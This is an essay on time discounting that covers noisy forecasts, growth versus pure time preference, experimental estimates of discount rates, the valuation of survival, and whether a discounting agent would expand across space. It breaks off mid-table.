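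Suppose α = 0.1 and μ = 0, and the agent can have 2 units of utility now or 3 units in ten periods. On average, the later reward looks like 3/2 = 1.5 units, so the agent usually takes the 2 units now. If both rewards are twenty periods further away, they look like 0.67 and 0.75 units on average, and the agent usually prefers the larger one. As the dates approach, its typical choice switches to the smaller reward.

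An observer who knows that the later reward is worth 3 could predict this reversal and might advise the agent to commit in advance. The agent would refuse, because distant events that look to it like they are worth 3 are worth only 1.5 on average. It overestimates many of them, and it can't tell that this one is an exception. It also expects its forecasts to improve as the dates approach, so it prefers to leave the choice open. The agent behaves like a hyperbolic discounter who doesn't foresee the reversal, but it does so because it lacks information, not self-control.

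The pothole example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the driver would lose 2 units by swerving and 4 by hitting the pothole. The average loss from hitting a pothole is 1 unit, with a variance of 1, and at this distance the noise in her estimate has a variance of 9. D is then 0.1, and on average she expects to lose 1.3 units by hitting it. She drives on, which is the right decision given what she can see.

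Better forecasts make this agent look more patient. If it could imagine an event four times, with independent errors, and average the results, the variance of the noise would fall to a quarter of its original value. α would then fall from 0.1 to 0.025, and the weight on a reward ten periods away would rise from 0.50 to 0.80. Gabaix and Laibson therefore expect people to appear to discount less when they have experience with a particular kind of choice or more time to think about it. For example, someone might seem more patient in decisions about their own trade than in decisions about an unfamiliar one.

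The discount curve is hyperbolic because the variance of the noise is assumed to grow in proportion to distance in time. If the noise were the same for all later rewards, with a quarter of the variance of the events, every later reward would have the same weight, 0.8, as in the β model of present bias. An exponential curve would require the noise to grow exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider implausible.

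The likeness to discounting also depends on a prior mean near zero. They argue that this is a natural starting point, since good and bad events are both common. Suppose instead that μ is 1 and α is still 0.1. An event worth 0.5 then seems worth 0.75 from ten periods away, so distance makes it more attractive. An event worth −1 seems neutral from ten periods away and mildly pleasant from further off. Pure time preference could make a bad event seem less bad, but could never make it seem good.

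A variant of the model replaces noise with limited thought. An event has N separate features, and the agent has time to consider only n of them, so its forecast reflects a fraction n/N of what matters. Suppose an event has 20 features, the agent can take 40 mental steps, and following one feature forward by one period takes one step. The agent can consider all 20 features if the event is two periods away, but only four if it is ten periods away, so D(10) is 4/20, or 0.2. Similarly, a student choosing a degree may clearly foresee how enjoyable next term will be but overlook most of the effects on the following forty years.

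### Programs that stop looking

A chess program that searches six moves ahead won't sacrifice a knight to win a queen on the ninth move. It will also take a piece its opponent has sacrificed if the resulting loss comes after the sixth move. In the online exchange about instrumental discounting, one commenter generalized from this that agents with little computing power act as though they valued short-term gains, and that they become more concerned with the future as their power grows.

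His opponent replied that chess was a bad example, because a win on move 50 is worth as much as a win on move 5. He also argued that failing to predict the future cannot make an agent stop caring about it, although an agent that already doesn't care will not bother to predict it. He said that when he was short of computing power, he would switch to a rougher method of calculation instead of cutting the calculation off.

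The objection is correct about the program's goal. The program gives full weight to everything it finds within six moves, regardless of delay. If it could search nine moves, it would accept the sacrifice, whereas a program that discounted later gains might find that it could win the queen and still keep the knight. But the first commenter was describing the program's behaviour, which does look short-sighted.

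How short-sighted a chess program looks depends on how it scores the positions where its search stops. The score is based on such things as the pieces left on the board, and it stands in for the rest of the game. This is the rougher method that the opponent had in mind, and it plays the same part as the prior in Gabaix and Laibson's model. With a good enough score, a shallow search would cause no apparent impatience. People do something similar when they put up with years of school for an income they cannot picture in detail. But a score quick enough to compute thousands of times tends to be wrong in unusual positions, such as those where a sacrifice is sound.

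### What each cause scales down

Three patient agents with logarithmic utility could all value a small extra unit in year 20 at 0.37 of a unit now. The first agent's resources grow by 5 per cent a year. The other two have level resources, but one faces a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, and the other has noisy forecasts with α = 0.085 and a prior mean of zero. The three would value the loss of half of everything they would use in year 20 differently.

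| Cause | An extra unit in year 20, compared with now | Losing half of that year's resources, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.37 | 1 |
| Risk of death | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Noisy forecasts | 0.37 | 0.37 on average |

Growth lowers only the value of extra units of resources. Halving the first agent's resources in either year lowers its utility by ln 2, or 0.69 units. The risk of death scales down all later utility. The second agent counts the same halving in the later year as a loss of 0.26 units, because it may not be alive then.

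The third agent also expects a loss of about 0.26 units on average, but only because its prior leads it to expect no change. If losses of this size were normal in its experience, its prior mean would be −0.69, and it would forecast the loss correctly at any distance.

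## How much of human impatience does this explain, and how could one tell?

A patient agent with growing resources can look impatient, but people who look impatient may really be impatient. A single choice between an earlier and a later payment is not enough to tell which they are, and sometimes even a long record of choices is not enough.

Steve Rayhawk, a commenter on LessWrong, gave the extreme example of investors who weigh gains and losses at different dates by the market rate of return. They may value assets for their own sake, with a built-in discount that happens to match the market rate. Or they may want to buy something in the distant future, and prefer to have assets early because the assets will have grown by then. If the return is 5 per cent a year, both kinds of investor value an asset received in year 20 at 0.37 of the same asset now, and they make the same trades. Rayhawk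 found the distant purchase the more plausible motive, but their trades would give no evidence for it.

A lasting change in the return would distinguish instrumental discounting from a built-in discount. If the return fell to 2 per cent, investors saving for a distant purchase would value the later asset at 0.67, while investors with a built-in discount would still value it at 0.37. Rayhawk pointed out that instrumental discounting lasts only as long as the circumstances that cause it.

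He then supposed that the investors with a distant purchase in mind forecast the returns and create new agents with the forecast built in as a fixed discount. If the new agents don't know about the purchase and can learn their own values only by observing their own behavior, it is unclear which motive is really theirs. Rayhawk suspected that something like this happens in people, who may come to feel that they want for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. If so, asking people why they prefer the earlier payment won't settle the matter either.

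Economists face a similar problem when they estimate discount rates from decisions about education or retirement. In their models, a person compares options by adding each option's immediate utility to the discounted value of the future it leads to. Suppose workers are on average indifferent about a training course that would add 10 units of utility later. They could be giving later utility full weight and disliking the course by 10 units, or giving it half weight and disliking the course by 5. A researcher who cannot observe how much they dislike the course cannot tell which weight they use.

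The economist John Rust proved a general version of this result in 1994. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, studied which further assumptions would make such models usable. The most common assumption, called an exclusion restriction, is that some variable changes the value of the future but not the utility of the present. For example, suppose two groups of workers dislike the course equally, but the first would gain 10 units from it later and the second would gain 20. If the course is 9 units more attractive to the second group, the weight on later utility is 0.9.

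*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) proves that an exclusion restriction generally narrows the weight on later utility to a finite set of values rather than one value. Estimating both a constant discount rate and an extra preference for the present takes at least two such restrictions, according to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025). A researcher who measures the later gain in money and ignores the workers' rising incomes will underestimate that weight.

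### How large are the measured rates?

If someone's resources grow by 2 per cent a year and η is between 1 and 2, growth discounting is 2 to 4 per cent a year. This is close to the official discount rates for public projects in the United States and Britain. Researchers have usually measured much higher rates in individuals.

*Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function* (Michaillat and Saez, 2019) summarises two surveys of such measurements. The first, by Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, covers 43 studies of experiments and real decisions published up to 2002. Michaillat and Saez took the average estimate from each study and found a median of 35 per cent a year. The second covers 16 later studies, mostly experiments with real payments, that allowed for an extra preference for the present. The median in these studies was 43 per cent, so the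 high rates do not come only from assuming a constant rate for people who are especially impatient about today.

Some recent estimates are far lower. *Functional Characterization of Choice-Implied Subjective Time in Intertemporal Financial Decisions* (2026) reports a median rate of 0.0133 per cent a day, or about 5 per cent a year, among 60 people making financial choices. The middle half ranged from about 3 to 13 per cent a year. The next table shows how fast resources would have to grow for growth discounting alone to produce each of these rates, using Groom and Maddison's estimate of 1.5 for η.

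| Measurement | Yearly discount rate | Value now of one unit in ten years | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people making financial choices | 5% | 0.61 | 3.3% |
| Median of 43 studies up to 2002 | 35% | 0.03 | 23% |
| Median of 16 later studies | 43% | 0.01 | 29% |

Growth of 3.3 per cent a year is quite possible for someone early in a career, but growth of 23 per cent would double their resources about every three years. Growth discounting can therefore explain only a small part of the typical result in the older studies.

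But a rate of 35 per cent is also too high to be pure time preference in the standard model. Someone with a δ of 35 per cent and logarithmic utility who could borrow and lend at 5 per cent would spend heavily at first and then cut their spending by about a quarter every year, which few people do. Economists who model whole economies typically assume a δ below 5 per cent, because they choose it to match interest rates.

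Michaillat and Saez explain the gap by supposing that people enjoy owning wealth, mainly for the social status it brings. People might then save at a low rate of return despite a high δ, like Rayhawk's investors, who value assets for their own sake. However, the enjoyment would have to be very large. With a real interest rate of 2 per cent and a δ of 43 per cent, holding an extra dollar for a year would have to add as much utility as spending 41 cents. It seems more likely that much of what experiments measure is not δ.

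### What else can a choice between payments measure?

Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue listed reasons why a choice between a smaller payment now and a larger one later may not reveal someone's time preference. People may not spend a payment when it arrives, so we can infer little from its date about when they will enjoy it. Someone who can borrow and lend may compare the offer with the interest rate, as Fisher separation implies. People may also doubt that the later payment will come. And they may allow for inflation, since at 3 per cent a year $103 next year buys what $100 buys now.

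Growth discounting belongs to another item on the list, the expectation that money will be more or less useful later. Concave utility is a separate item because it affects the results even if someone's resources never grow. Doubling a payment less than doubles its utility, so they may demand a surprisingly large sum to wait. Finally, people may have formed habits, be hungry or tempted when they choose, or enjoy looking forward to something.

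Most of these effects raise the measured discount rate, but the pleasure of anticipation can lower it, since someone may put off a good dinner to look forward to it. A researcher who ignores all of them will therefore usually overestimate impatience. The size of the error is hard to estimate because the size of each effect depends on what people do with the money and what they believe about the future.

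### Correcting for concave utility

The best-known attempt at a correction is by Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*. They asked Danish adults to choose between gambles, as well as between earlier and later payments. They used the gambles to estimate how concave each person's utility was, and allowed for this when they estimated the discount rate. This lowered the average rate from about 25 per cent a year, estimated assuming linear utility, to about 10 per cent. In a later experiment with 413 Danish adults, members of the same group found an average discount rate of 9 per cent a year and no sign of present bias.

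A simplified example shows how concavity can have such a large effect. Suppose someone is indifferent between 3,000 kroner now and 3,750 in a year. If their utility is linear, their discount rate is 25 per cent. Now suppose instead that η is 0.75 and that they think of the payment as an addition to a single day's spending of 120 kroner. The later payment then adds only 10 per cent more utility than the earlier one, so their discount rate is 10 per cent.

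The correction depends heavily on how much other spending people add the payment to. If the person adds it to a whole year's spending of 43,800 kroner, the extra 3,750 is small enough for utility to be almost linear, and the rate is still 24 per cent. Someone who spread the payment over the rest of their life would have even less reason to treat the two sums differently. It's not obvious whether people in experiments consider the payment alone or add it to what they expect to spend that day, that month or over many years.

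This is also a problem for explanations based on growth, because if people consider a prize on its own, growth in their other resources cannot affect its value. In the example with a single day's spending, growth of 2 per cent a year would lower the value of the later payment by only about 0.3 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for a small payment. The two explanations cannot both have their full effect on the same choice, because a large correction for concavity requires people to ignore most of their resources, while growth discounting requires them to take those resources into account.

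Using gambles to measure concavity has the further weakness that people may dislike risk for other reasons, as Hammitt objects. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger avoided gambles in an experiment they published in 2012. As *Temptation* (2024) describes the method, people divide a sum of money between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates. Someone with linear utility puts everything on whichever date gives the better deal, while someone with concave utility tends to spread the money. In the standard model, the amounts c₀ and c_t that they choose satisfy

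ln(c_t / c₀) = (ln R − δt) / η

where R is the number of units that they get later for each unit they give up now. How strongly people respond to changes in R reveals η, and how their choices change with the delay reveals δ.

Andreoni and Sprenger found that utility was close to linear and that the average discount rate was roughly 25 to 35 per cent a year, well above the corrected Danish figure. So the estimated discount rate depends on whether concavity is estimated from attitudes to risk or from choices over time. But their method does not remove growth discounting. The c in the formula should include everything a person spends, not just the money from the experiment. Someone who expects to be richer later will put more of the prize on the earlier date, which looks like a higher δ unless the researcher knows about their other resources.

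The time people take to choose also gives some information, since a slow choice suggests the options were nearly equal. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) compares estimates made with and without response times for 100 people. Adding response times raised the estimated weight on later rewards for almost 90 per cent of the people, but the paper describes the bias in the usual estimates as slight.

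### Do people in experiments expect to be richer?

The economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need in a month, a year and ten years to match $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. Researchers have often cited these answers as evidence of hyperbolic discounting and serious self-control problems.

Noor asked instead what a perfectly patient person would have to expect to give those answers. He pointed out that people who need money urgently are especially likely to sign up for paid experiments, and that many of them expect to have more money soon. In one study, 76 undergraduates rated when they would have more slack in their budgets, from 1 (much more now) to 10 (much more in a month). The average was 7.0.

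Noor's calculation uses the utility function u(c) = −e^(−ac), up to a constant and a positive factor, where a larger a means more concave utility. For this function η equals a·c, so it rises with spending. The table gives his results for several values of a, and the η that each implies for someone who spends $1,000 a month.

| Basis for a | a | Rise in monthly spending expected by next month | by next year | in ten years | η at $1,000 a month |
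|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American consumption data | 0.124 | $0.70 | $1.40 | $1.40 | 124 |
| Gambles for large stakes | 0.032 | $6.70 | $23.10 | $28.80 | 32 |
| Illustration | 0.010 | $26.30 | $103.80 | $151.30 | 10 |
| Choices of car insurance | 0.0031 | $90.30 | $371.20 | $570.70 | 3.1 |

With the estimate from consumption data, someone with no pure time preference would give Thaler's answers if they expected to spend just $1.40 more a month a year from now. Adding some pure time preference would make the required rise smaller, or turn it into a fall. Noor also notes that the expected rise can come after the last payment date. Someone who can save but not borrow can spread an early prize over more lean months before their income rises.

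These small rises depend on very concave utility. An η of 124 is about eighty times Groom and Maddison's estimate, and it implies strange choices. The person in the top row would rather have $16 now than a million dollars in a year, because even $15 in a single month gives them about 84 per cent of the most utility that any sum could add. The person in the bottom row would take $125 now over the million. The calculation assumes that people spend each prize in the month it arrives, which may be reasonable for $15 but not for a million. Noor mentions that utility could become less concave for larger sums, and acknowledges that some studies find much lower values of a, which would require drastic changes in spending.

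If η is constant at 1.5 and the prizes are treated as small, spending would have to rise by 21 per cent in a month, more than double in a year, and reach about three and a half times its present level in ten years to explain Thaler's answers. A student about to start a first job might expect growth like this, but the median person in most experiments is much less likely to.

A comparison between groups also counts against the argument. People who expect to be poorer can save, so growth discounting should be steepest among people who expect to be richer but cannot borrow, which describes students well. Yet Michaillat and Saez report that students and other people do not seem to differ systematically in how they discount. Noor could reply that other volunteers for paid experiments may be short of money too.

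### Tests that allow for changing resources

Gerber and Rohde (2010), in *Eliciting Discount Functions when Baseline Consumption changes over Time*, proposed a way to separate growth discounting from pure time preference. The researcher asks a person what chance of getting a sum of money now would be as good as getting the same sum for certain later, instead of asking how much money now would be as good as the later payment. The person answers for both a small sum and a large one.

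Suppose a patient agent with logarithmic utility has 100 units of resources now and expects 200 later. The agent values a 51 per cent chance of gaining 10 units now as much as a certain gain of 10 units later. For a gain of 100 units, the chance has to be 58 per cent. The larger gain loses less of its value through the delay because it makes a big difference even to a richer agent. For an impatient agent whose resources stay constant and who gives later utility half weight, the chance is 50 per cent for both gains. A researcher who also measures the utility function from choices between gambles can use the two probabilities to calculate both the expected rise in resources and the weight on later utility.

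Gerber and Rohde assume that an extra unit of resources makes people less averse to risk, and there is considerable evidence for this. With the utility function in Noor's calculation, the answers would be the same for both sums and the test would be uninformative. Different answers could also come from the magnitude effect, which is people's tendency to be more patient about larger rewards. *Optimal Discounting* (Noor and Takeoka, 2021) reviews substantial evidence for this effect. Someone who gives more weight to a later reward simply because it is large would also demand a higher chance of getting it now, and this would be wrongly taken as a sign that they expect to become richer.

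Webb describes comparisons that don't depend on the shape of utility. A person compares having a better standard of living for one period with having it for another, with the same basic standard the rest of the time. Suppose someone is indifferent between the better standard for the next 12 months and the better standard for 15 months starting a year from now. If they discount utility at a constant rate, that rate must be about 20 per cent a year. A patient person would be indifferent only if both periods were equally long.

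The size of the improvement cancels out because it is the same in both periods. Growing resources can't affect the answer either, because the question fixes how well the person lives at every date. This is difficult to arrange in practice, since an experimenter can pay people a bonus for a year but can't set their whole standard of living. If their other income grows, a later bonus will again be less useful to them.

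### Money, work and food

Researchers can also avoid some of the problems with money by offering something that people cannot save, lend or borrow. In a study published in 2015, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger asked people to divide tedious tasks between two dates, then asked them again when the earlier date arrived. They ran a matching experiment with money. Present bias was small for money, with a β of about 0.97, and larger for work, with a β of about 0.9. A β of 1 would mean that people gave the present no extra weight.

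The difference appears in other studies too. *Temptation* reports a 2021 meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer, which found no evidence of present bias in choices over money. For work, the average β was between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on how they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

Growth discounting would lead us to expect the opposite. Someone who expects a higher income has a reason to want money early, but a higher income does not make an hour of tedious work next week less unpleasant. They might expect to have more free time next week, which would be a good reason to postpone the work, and if they turn out to be wrong, they may postpone it again. But in the study by Augenblick and his co-authors, people who were more present-biased about work were also more likely to want to bind themselves to a plan. A patient agent with correct expectations would have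 no use for such a commitment, and someone who was merely too optimistic about their free time would not see the need for it.

Michaillat and Saez report that, in experiments, discount rates are systematically higher for food and other things that people consume at once than for money. A rise in income over several years has little effect on how much someone enjoys a snack, so growth discounting cannot explain the higher rates. People who can save and borrow have less reason to be impatient about money, which may be part of the explanation.

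Experiments with animals make the mismatch even clearer. Gabaix and Laibson describe research by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys chose between earlier and later rewards on a computer. In an abstract task, the monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 per cent a second, so that a reward lost half its value in about seven seconds. For growth to explain this under logarithmic utility, a monkey's resources would have to double every seven seconds. The same monkeys discounted very little in a task that had similar delays but resembled foraging. Their prospects and time preference probably didn't change that much between the two tasks. Blanchard and Hayden concluded that animals look impulsive because they have trouble understanding the structure of the abstract task.

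People's impatient choices may partly have the same cause. Gabaix and Laibson's model attributes apparent impatience to poor foresight. They cite studies in which people looked more patient after being trained to imagine the future or given more time to think. In another study, researchers explained the benefits of delaying Social Security to older American workers, and early retirement was four percentage points lower a year later. Growth discounting doesn't predict these changes, since a lesson in imagining the future doesn't alter anyone's income. These results don't rule out pure time preference, because someone who cares less about the future can still respond to better information about it.

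### Which findings can growth account for?

If growth is 2 per cent a year and η is 1.5, growth discounting is 3 per cent a year. That is less than a tenth of the 35 per cent in the older studies, nearly a third of the corrected Danish rate and more than half of the 5 per cent in the 2026 study of financial choices. These shares assume that people take all their resources into account, and are smaller if people consider prizes mostly in isolation from their other resources.

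Growth can explain much more for particular people, as well as certain patterns in their choices. In a survey by Ainslie and Haslam, most people said they preferred a $100 cheque immediately to a $200 cheque in two years, but did not prefer $100 in six years to $200 in eight. A patient student with logarithmic utility would give these answers if she expected her spending to more than double within two years and to rise slowly after six. She would have no problem with self-control, and would still want the $200 if asked again in year six.

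The magnitude effect, the usual finding that people are more patient about larger sums, is harder to reconcile with growth. Suppose that a patient person spends $1,000 this month and will spend $1,100 in the same month next year, and that they spend any payment in the month it arrives. With logarithmic utility, they value every payment next year at 91 per cent of its amount, however large it is. With an η of 2, they value $10 next year at about 83 per cent of its amount but $1,000 at only 76 per cent, so they are less patient about the larger sum. With an η of 1/2, they are more patient about the larger sum, but only slightly, valuing $10 at 95 per cent and $1,000 at 96 per cent.

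Noor and Takeoka suggest a different explanation, in which caring about one's future self takes mental effort and a larger reward makes more effort worthwhile. For example, suppose that the effort of giving a later reward a weight D lowers utility by D² units. The best weight is then half the reward's utility, so a reward worth 1 unit gets a weight of 0.5 and one worth 1.6 gets 0.8. The person's income doesn't have to change. They point out that the usual measurements of the magnitude effect also rest on assumptions about background spending, for instance that it stays the same over time. But unless utility has an unusual shape, income growth could produce the effect on its own only if it varied with the size of the prize.

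Studies also commonly find that people discount gains more steeply than losses, which is called the sign effect. Growth discounting treats small gains and losses alike, because gaining or losing a dollar matters less to someone richer. For large sums and an η of 2, it does discount gains more steeply, but only slightly. The person whose monthly spending will rise from $1,000 to $1,100 values a gain of $100 next year at $82 now, and a loss of $100 at $83. Someone who is as eager to pay a $100 fine today as to collect $100 today must have some other reason for one of those choices.

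## Does such an agent neglect the distant future?

The patient agent in the earlier example has logarithmic utility and resources that start at 100 units and grow by 5 per cent a year. By year 100 it will be using 14,841 units a year, and an extra unit then will be worth only 0.67 per cent of an extra unit now. The agent would therefore turn down an investment that took 1 unit today and returned 100 units in year 100, because those 100 units are worth only 0.67 of a unit to it now. It gives utility in year 100 the same weight as utility today, and values the extra units less only because it will already have so many.

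Such an agent does not neglect the distant future. It gets ln 100 = 4.6 units of utility this year and ln 14,841 = 9.6 in year 100, so the later year adds about twice as much to its total. Living on half its resources for a year would lower its utility by ln 2, or 0.69 units, so it would accept thirteen such years in a row to avoid losing year 100 altogether. To remove a 1 per cent chance of that loss, it would give up about 9 of this year's 100 units of resources.

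The discount function depends on the slope of the utility curve at the level of resources the agent will already have, while a year's value depends on the curve's height at that level. Over two centuries, an extra unit in every year of the first century is worth about 20 units now, and an extra unit in every year of the second is worth 0.14. Yet the second century contains 63 per cent of the total utility.

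In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord treats the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve showing how well things are going at each moment. The value of changing the future is the area between the old curve and the new one. An extra unit in year 100 raises the agent's curve by less than a ten-thousandth of a unit of utility, while extinction removes the whole area from then on.

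An impatient agent can have the same discount function as a patient one and make very different choices about survival. If its resources stay at 100 units and its δ is 5 per cent, it also values an extra unit in year 100 at 0.7 per cent of one now. But it scales down the whole year's utility by the same factor, from 4.6 to 0.03. It would therefore give up only about 3 of this year's units to be sure of living through year 100.

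### The price of a year

This distinction matters to governments when a project saves lives as well as money. The British discount rate of 3.5 per cent includes 2 percentage points for growing consumption. HM Treasury's *Discounting* guidance (2026) leaves out those 2 points for effects on health and life, because an extra year of life adds no less utility when people are richer. These effects are therefore discounted at 1.5 per cent. Both rates decline after year 30. £1 million of ordinary benefits in year 60 counts as about £147,000 today, while 100 years of life in year 60 count as about 44 years.

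In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended abolishing the separate discount rate for health. Officials would instead convert each year's health effects into money at that year's value, then discount the money as usual. If the money value of health rises by about 2 per cent a year, this gives nearly the same answer as the current method. According to Gravelle and colleagues (2007), the discount rate for health is roughly the rate for consumption minus the growth rate of health's value. Hoel and Sterner's rate for environmental quality has the same form.

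The formula also works for the agent with logarithmic utility. It would give up 0.46 units now to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing the current year, and 143 units in year 100 to remove the same risk to that year. Each unit in year 100 is worth about 0.7 per cent of a unit now, so those 143 units are worth 0.96 units now, and protecting the later year is worth about twice as much as protecting the current one. The amount it would give up to protect a year initially rises by about 6.1 per cent annually. Subtracting this from its 5 per cent discount rate for resources gives about −1.1 per cent, so it slightly favours later years over earlier ones.

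A discount rate is still not a good tool for judging whether a society will survive. It is meant for valuing a small extra unit, whereas the end of a society removes whole years. Freeman and Groom recommend a direct analysis of welfare for the largest and longest projects, including any effects more than 125 years away.

### Where is zero?

The figures 4.6 and 9.6 depend on the unit used to count resources. The logarithm is zero at 1 unit, so a year with 1 unit is treated as worth the same as no year at all. If the same resources were counted in tenths of a unit, the formula would give 6.9 for this year and 11.9 for year 100.

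Adding a constant to every year's utility can change an agent's choice only if that choice affects how many years the agent has, because otherwise every plan gains the same amount. When it does, zero has to be the level at which the agent doesn't mind whether it has the year or not. The table shows four agents with logarithmic utility and different neutral levels.

| Resources in a neutral year | Utility this year | Utility in year 100 | Value of an extra unit in year 100, relative to now |
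|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4.6 | 9.6 | 0.007 |
| 50 units | 0.7 | 5.7 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 units | −2.3 | 2.7 | 0.007 |
| 20,000 units | −5.3 | −0.3 | 0.007 |

All four agents would make the same choices between dated payments, but they value survival differently. To keep year 100, the first would live on half its resources for thirteen years, and the second would do so for eight. The third finds its present life worse than nothing and would skip the next 46 years if it could still have the good years after them. The fourth would give up resources to avoid reaching year 100, even though it will be 148 times richer by then.

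So an observer cannot tell from the discount rate whether a patient agent wants a long future. The observer would need to see choices that affect survival, such as how much the agent gives up to reduce its risk of death. Even these choices would be hard to interpret without knowing δ, since an impatient agent would also give up little to protect a distant year.

### When further growth adds almost nothing

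When η is above 1, utility approaches a ceiling as resources grow. This makes growth discounting very steep, but distant years keep their value. The next table assumes that a year with 50 units is neutral and that resources again grow from 100 units by 5 per cent a year.

| η | An extra unit in year 100, relative to now | The whole of year 100, relative to this year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 296 |
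| 1/2 | 0.08 | 39 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 2.0 |

With η = 2, an extra unit of resources in year 100 is worth about 1/22,000 of one now, yet year 100 as a whole is worth twice as much as this year. That is already within half a per cent of the most a year can be worth, so doubling the agent's resources in that year would add almost nothing. Losing the year would remove nearly all the value a year can have.

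This affects how much risk an agent should take for growth. Suppose it could double its resources in year 100 at some risk of losing the year altogether. The agent with η = 1 would accept a risk of up to 11 per cent, and the agent with η = 2 only up to 0.17 per cent. The second agent is more careful about surviving into the distant future, although an observer who saw it repeatedly refuse long investments might think it indifferent to that future.

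### Goetz's argument

Phil Goetz (2011), in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on LessWrong, argued that rational agents should ignore the distant future. He imagined a civilisation that spreads from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light and gets utility in proportion to the number of stars it has reached. Since the galaxy is roughly a flat disc, that number grows as the square of time, at about 120t² after t years. Goetz then discounted utility by half every ten years, because investments roughly double in value over that period. This is a rate of 6.9 per cent a year. An exponential fall eventually outweighs any polynomial rise, so the discounted total is

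∫₀^∞ 120t²·e^(−0.069t) dt

and is finite. Goetz calculated that everything after the first ten years makes up only 3.3 per cent of it. He concluded that it would scarcely matter if all life died out from staying on one planet, and that people might not want to entrust the universe to an agent that maximises expected utility.

Goetz had the figure the wrong way round. A commenter called Dreaded_Anomaly calculated the total as about 721,000, of which the first ten years contribute 24,000, or 3.3 per cent, and later years the other 97 per cent. Goetz wasn't persuaded, but the commenter was right. Even with the correction, the agent still neglects the distant future, but the neglect starts later. Half of the total comes within 39 years and 99 per cent within about 121, while everything after year 1,000 contributes around 2 parts in 10²⁷. Reaching the edge of the galaxy would take 50,000 years,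 which is far into the period that contributes almost nothing.

If the agent really has a δ of 6.9 per cent, Goetz's conclusion follows. Several commenters took this as a reason to reject such a δ, since people seem to care about what happens after they die. Yudkowsky replied that rational agents can care about whatever they like, so nothing forces them to discount this way. Goetz thought these replies were too easy, because he had taken the discount rate from the market, not from anyone's feelings about the future.

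But Goetz applied the market rate to utility, when it is a rate for resources. In his model utility is proportional to the number of stars, so η is zero and growth gives a patient agent no reason to discount. The agent might still prefer to have resources early if it could invest them, but the return could not stay at 6.9 per cent in this model, because the number of stars reached grows by only about 2/t a year, which is 2 per cent in year 100 and 0.2 per cent in year 1,000. Paul Christiano made this objection in the comments. Goetz's argument assumes that physics limits growth, so investments cannot keep growing exponentially for ever.

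### How long does growth discounting last?

In the discussion of *Rationalists don't care about the future*, Rayhawk replied to Goetz that instrumental discounting lasts only as long as its causes. He added that such a paradox is a sign that someone has mistaken an instrumental value for an intrinsic one, because an instrumental value stops applying when its conditions no longer hold.

His claim is easy to check for growth discounting. A sphere that expands at a constant speed has a volume proportional to t³. If the agent's resources grow in the same way, their growth rate is 3/t, and the discount rate is

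ηg = 3η/t

With η = 1, the rate is 3 per cent in year 100, 0.3 per cent in year 1,000 and 0.0003 per cent in year 1,000,000. The rate tends to zero for any η. The value of a unit at date t, relative to one at an earlier date s, is (s/t)^(3η). For η = 1, a unit in year 1,000 is worth a thousandth of a unit in year 100. If the rate had stayed at 3 per cent for those 900 years, it would have been worth about 2 trillionths of a unit in year 100.

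Whole years don't become less valuable to the agent as the value of an extra unit of resources falls towards zero. In year 1,000, the agent has a thousand times the resources it had in year 100. With logarithmic utility, an extra unit is then worth only a thousandth as much, but the year as a whole has 6.9 more units of utility.

Goetz objected that only exponential discounting is consistent, so an agent whose discount rate declines would be irrational. Rayhawk answered that the proof applies to agents that always measure their weights from the present moment. Strotz's result implies that a patient agent keeps to its plans even though its discount rate for resources declines.

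Goetz also saw a problem with the opposite view, because an agent that cares about the distant future as much as the present might sacrifice nearly everyone alive for the sake of those to come. Instrumental discounting solves only part of this problem, though the commenter Tim Tyler thought it was enough. Growth discounting limits what a patient agent will give up to make an already rich future richer, but not what it will give up to prevent that future from being lost.

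Pure time preference may not prevent such sacrifices either. Carl Shulman pointed out that physics might allow exponential growth after all. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that utility can grow by 8 per cent a year for ever. Even at a discount rate of 6.9 per cent, each year beyond about 1,300 years from now would then count for more in expectation than the present year. Shulman said that his concern for this possibility was limited, and concluded that discounting by date is a poor way to represent people's limited concern for strangers in the far future.

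### Would a discounter stop expanding?

Even an agent with a high δ might still expand into space. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, Nick Bostrom (2012) considers an agent that discounts future resources exponentially and can gain them only at a polynomial rate. He argues that discounting shrinks the present value of the resources spent on later expansion as well as the resources gained, so expansion need not stop being worthwhile. If the agent will launch a probe in 100 million years, both the benefit and the resources needed to build it have almost no value to the agent today.

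To check this, suppose that a probe costs k units at date t and brings in R units after a journey of s years. If these amounts are small compared with the agent's resources, it should launch the probe when R·D(t+s) is greater than k·D(t). With exponential discounting at a rate ρ, the condition is

R > k·e^(ρs)

The launch date has dropped out, as Bostrom claims, but the length of the journey remains. He acknowledges this when he says that the two discounts match up to a constant factor, which can be enormous. At 5 per cent a year, a probe must bring in 1.28 times its cost if the journey takes 5 years, and 148 times its cost if it takes 100. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so no reward could justify the journey. An exponential discounter would spread from star to star but stop at the edge of its own galaxy, unless it found a much shorter route to the next one.

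For growth discounting, the argument is stronger. If resources grow as t³, the condition becomes

R > k·(1 + s/t)^(3η)

Here the launch date matters, and a later date favours expansion. As t increases, a journey of any given length takes up a smaller share of the agent's history, so the agent's resources grow proportionally less during it. The table shows how many units a probe must bring in for each unit put into it, with η = 1.

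| Length of journey | Exponential discounting at 5 per cent, any launch date | Growth discounting, launch in year 1,000 | Growth discounting, launch in year 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.28 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
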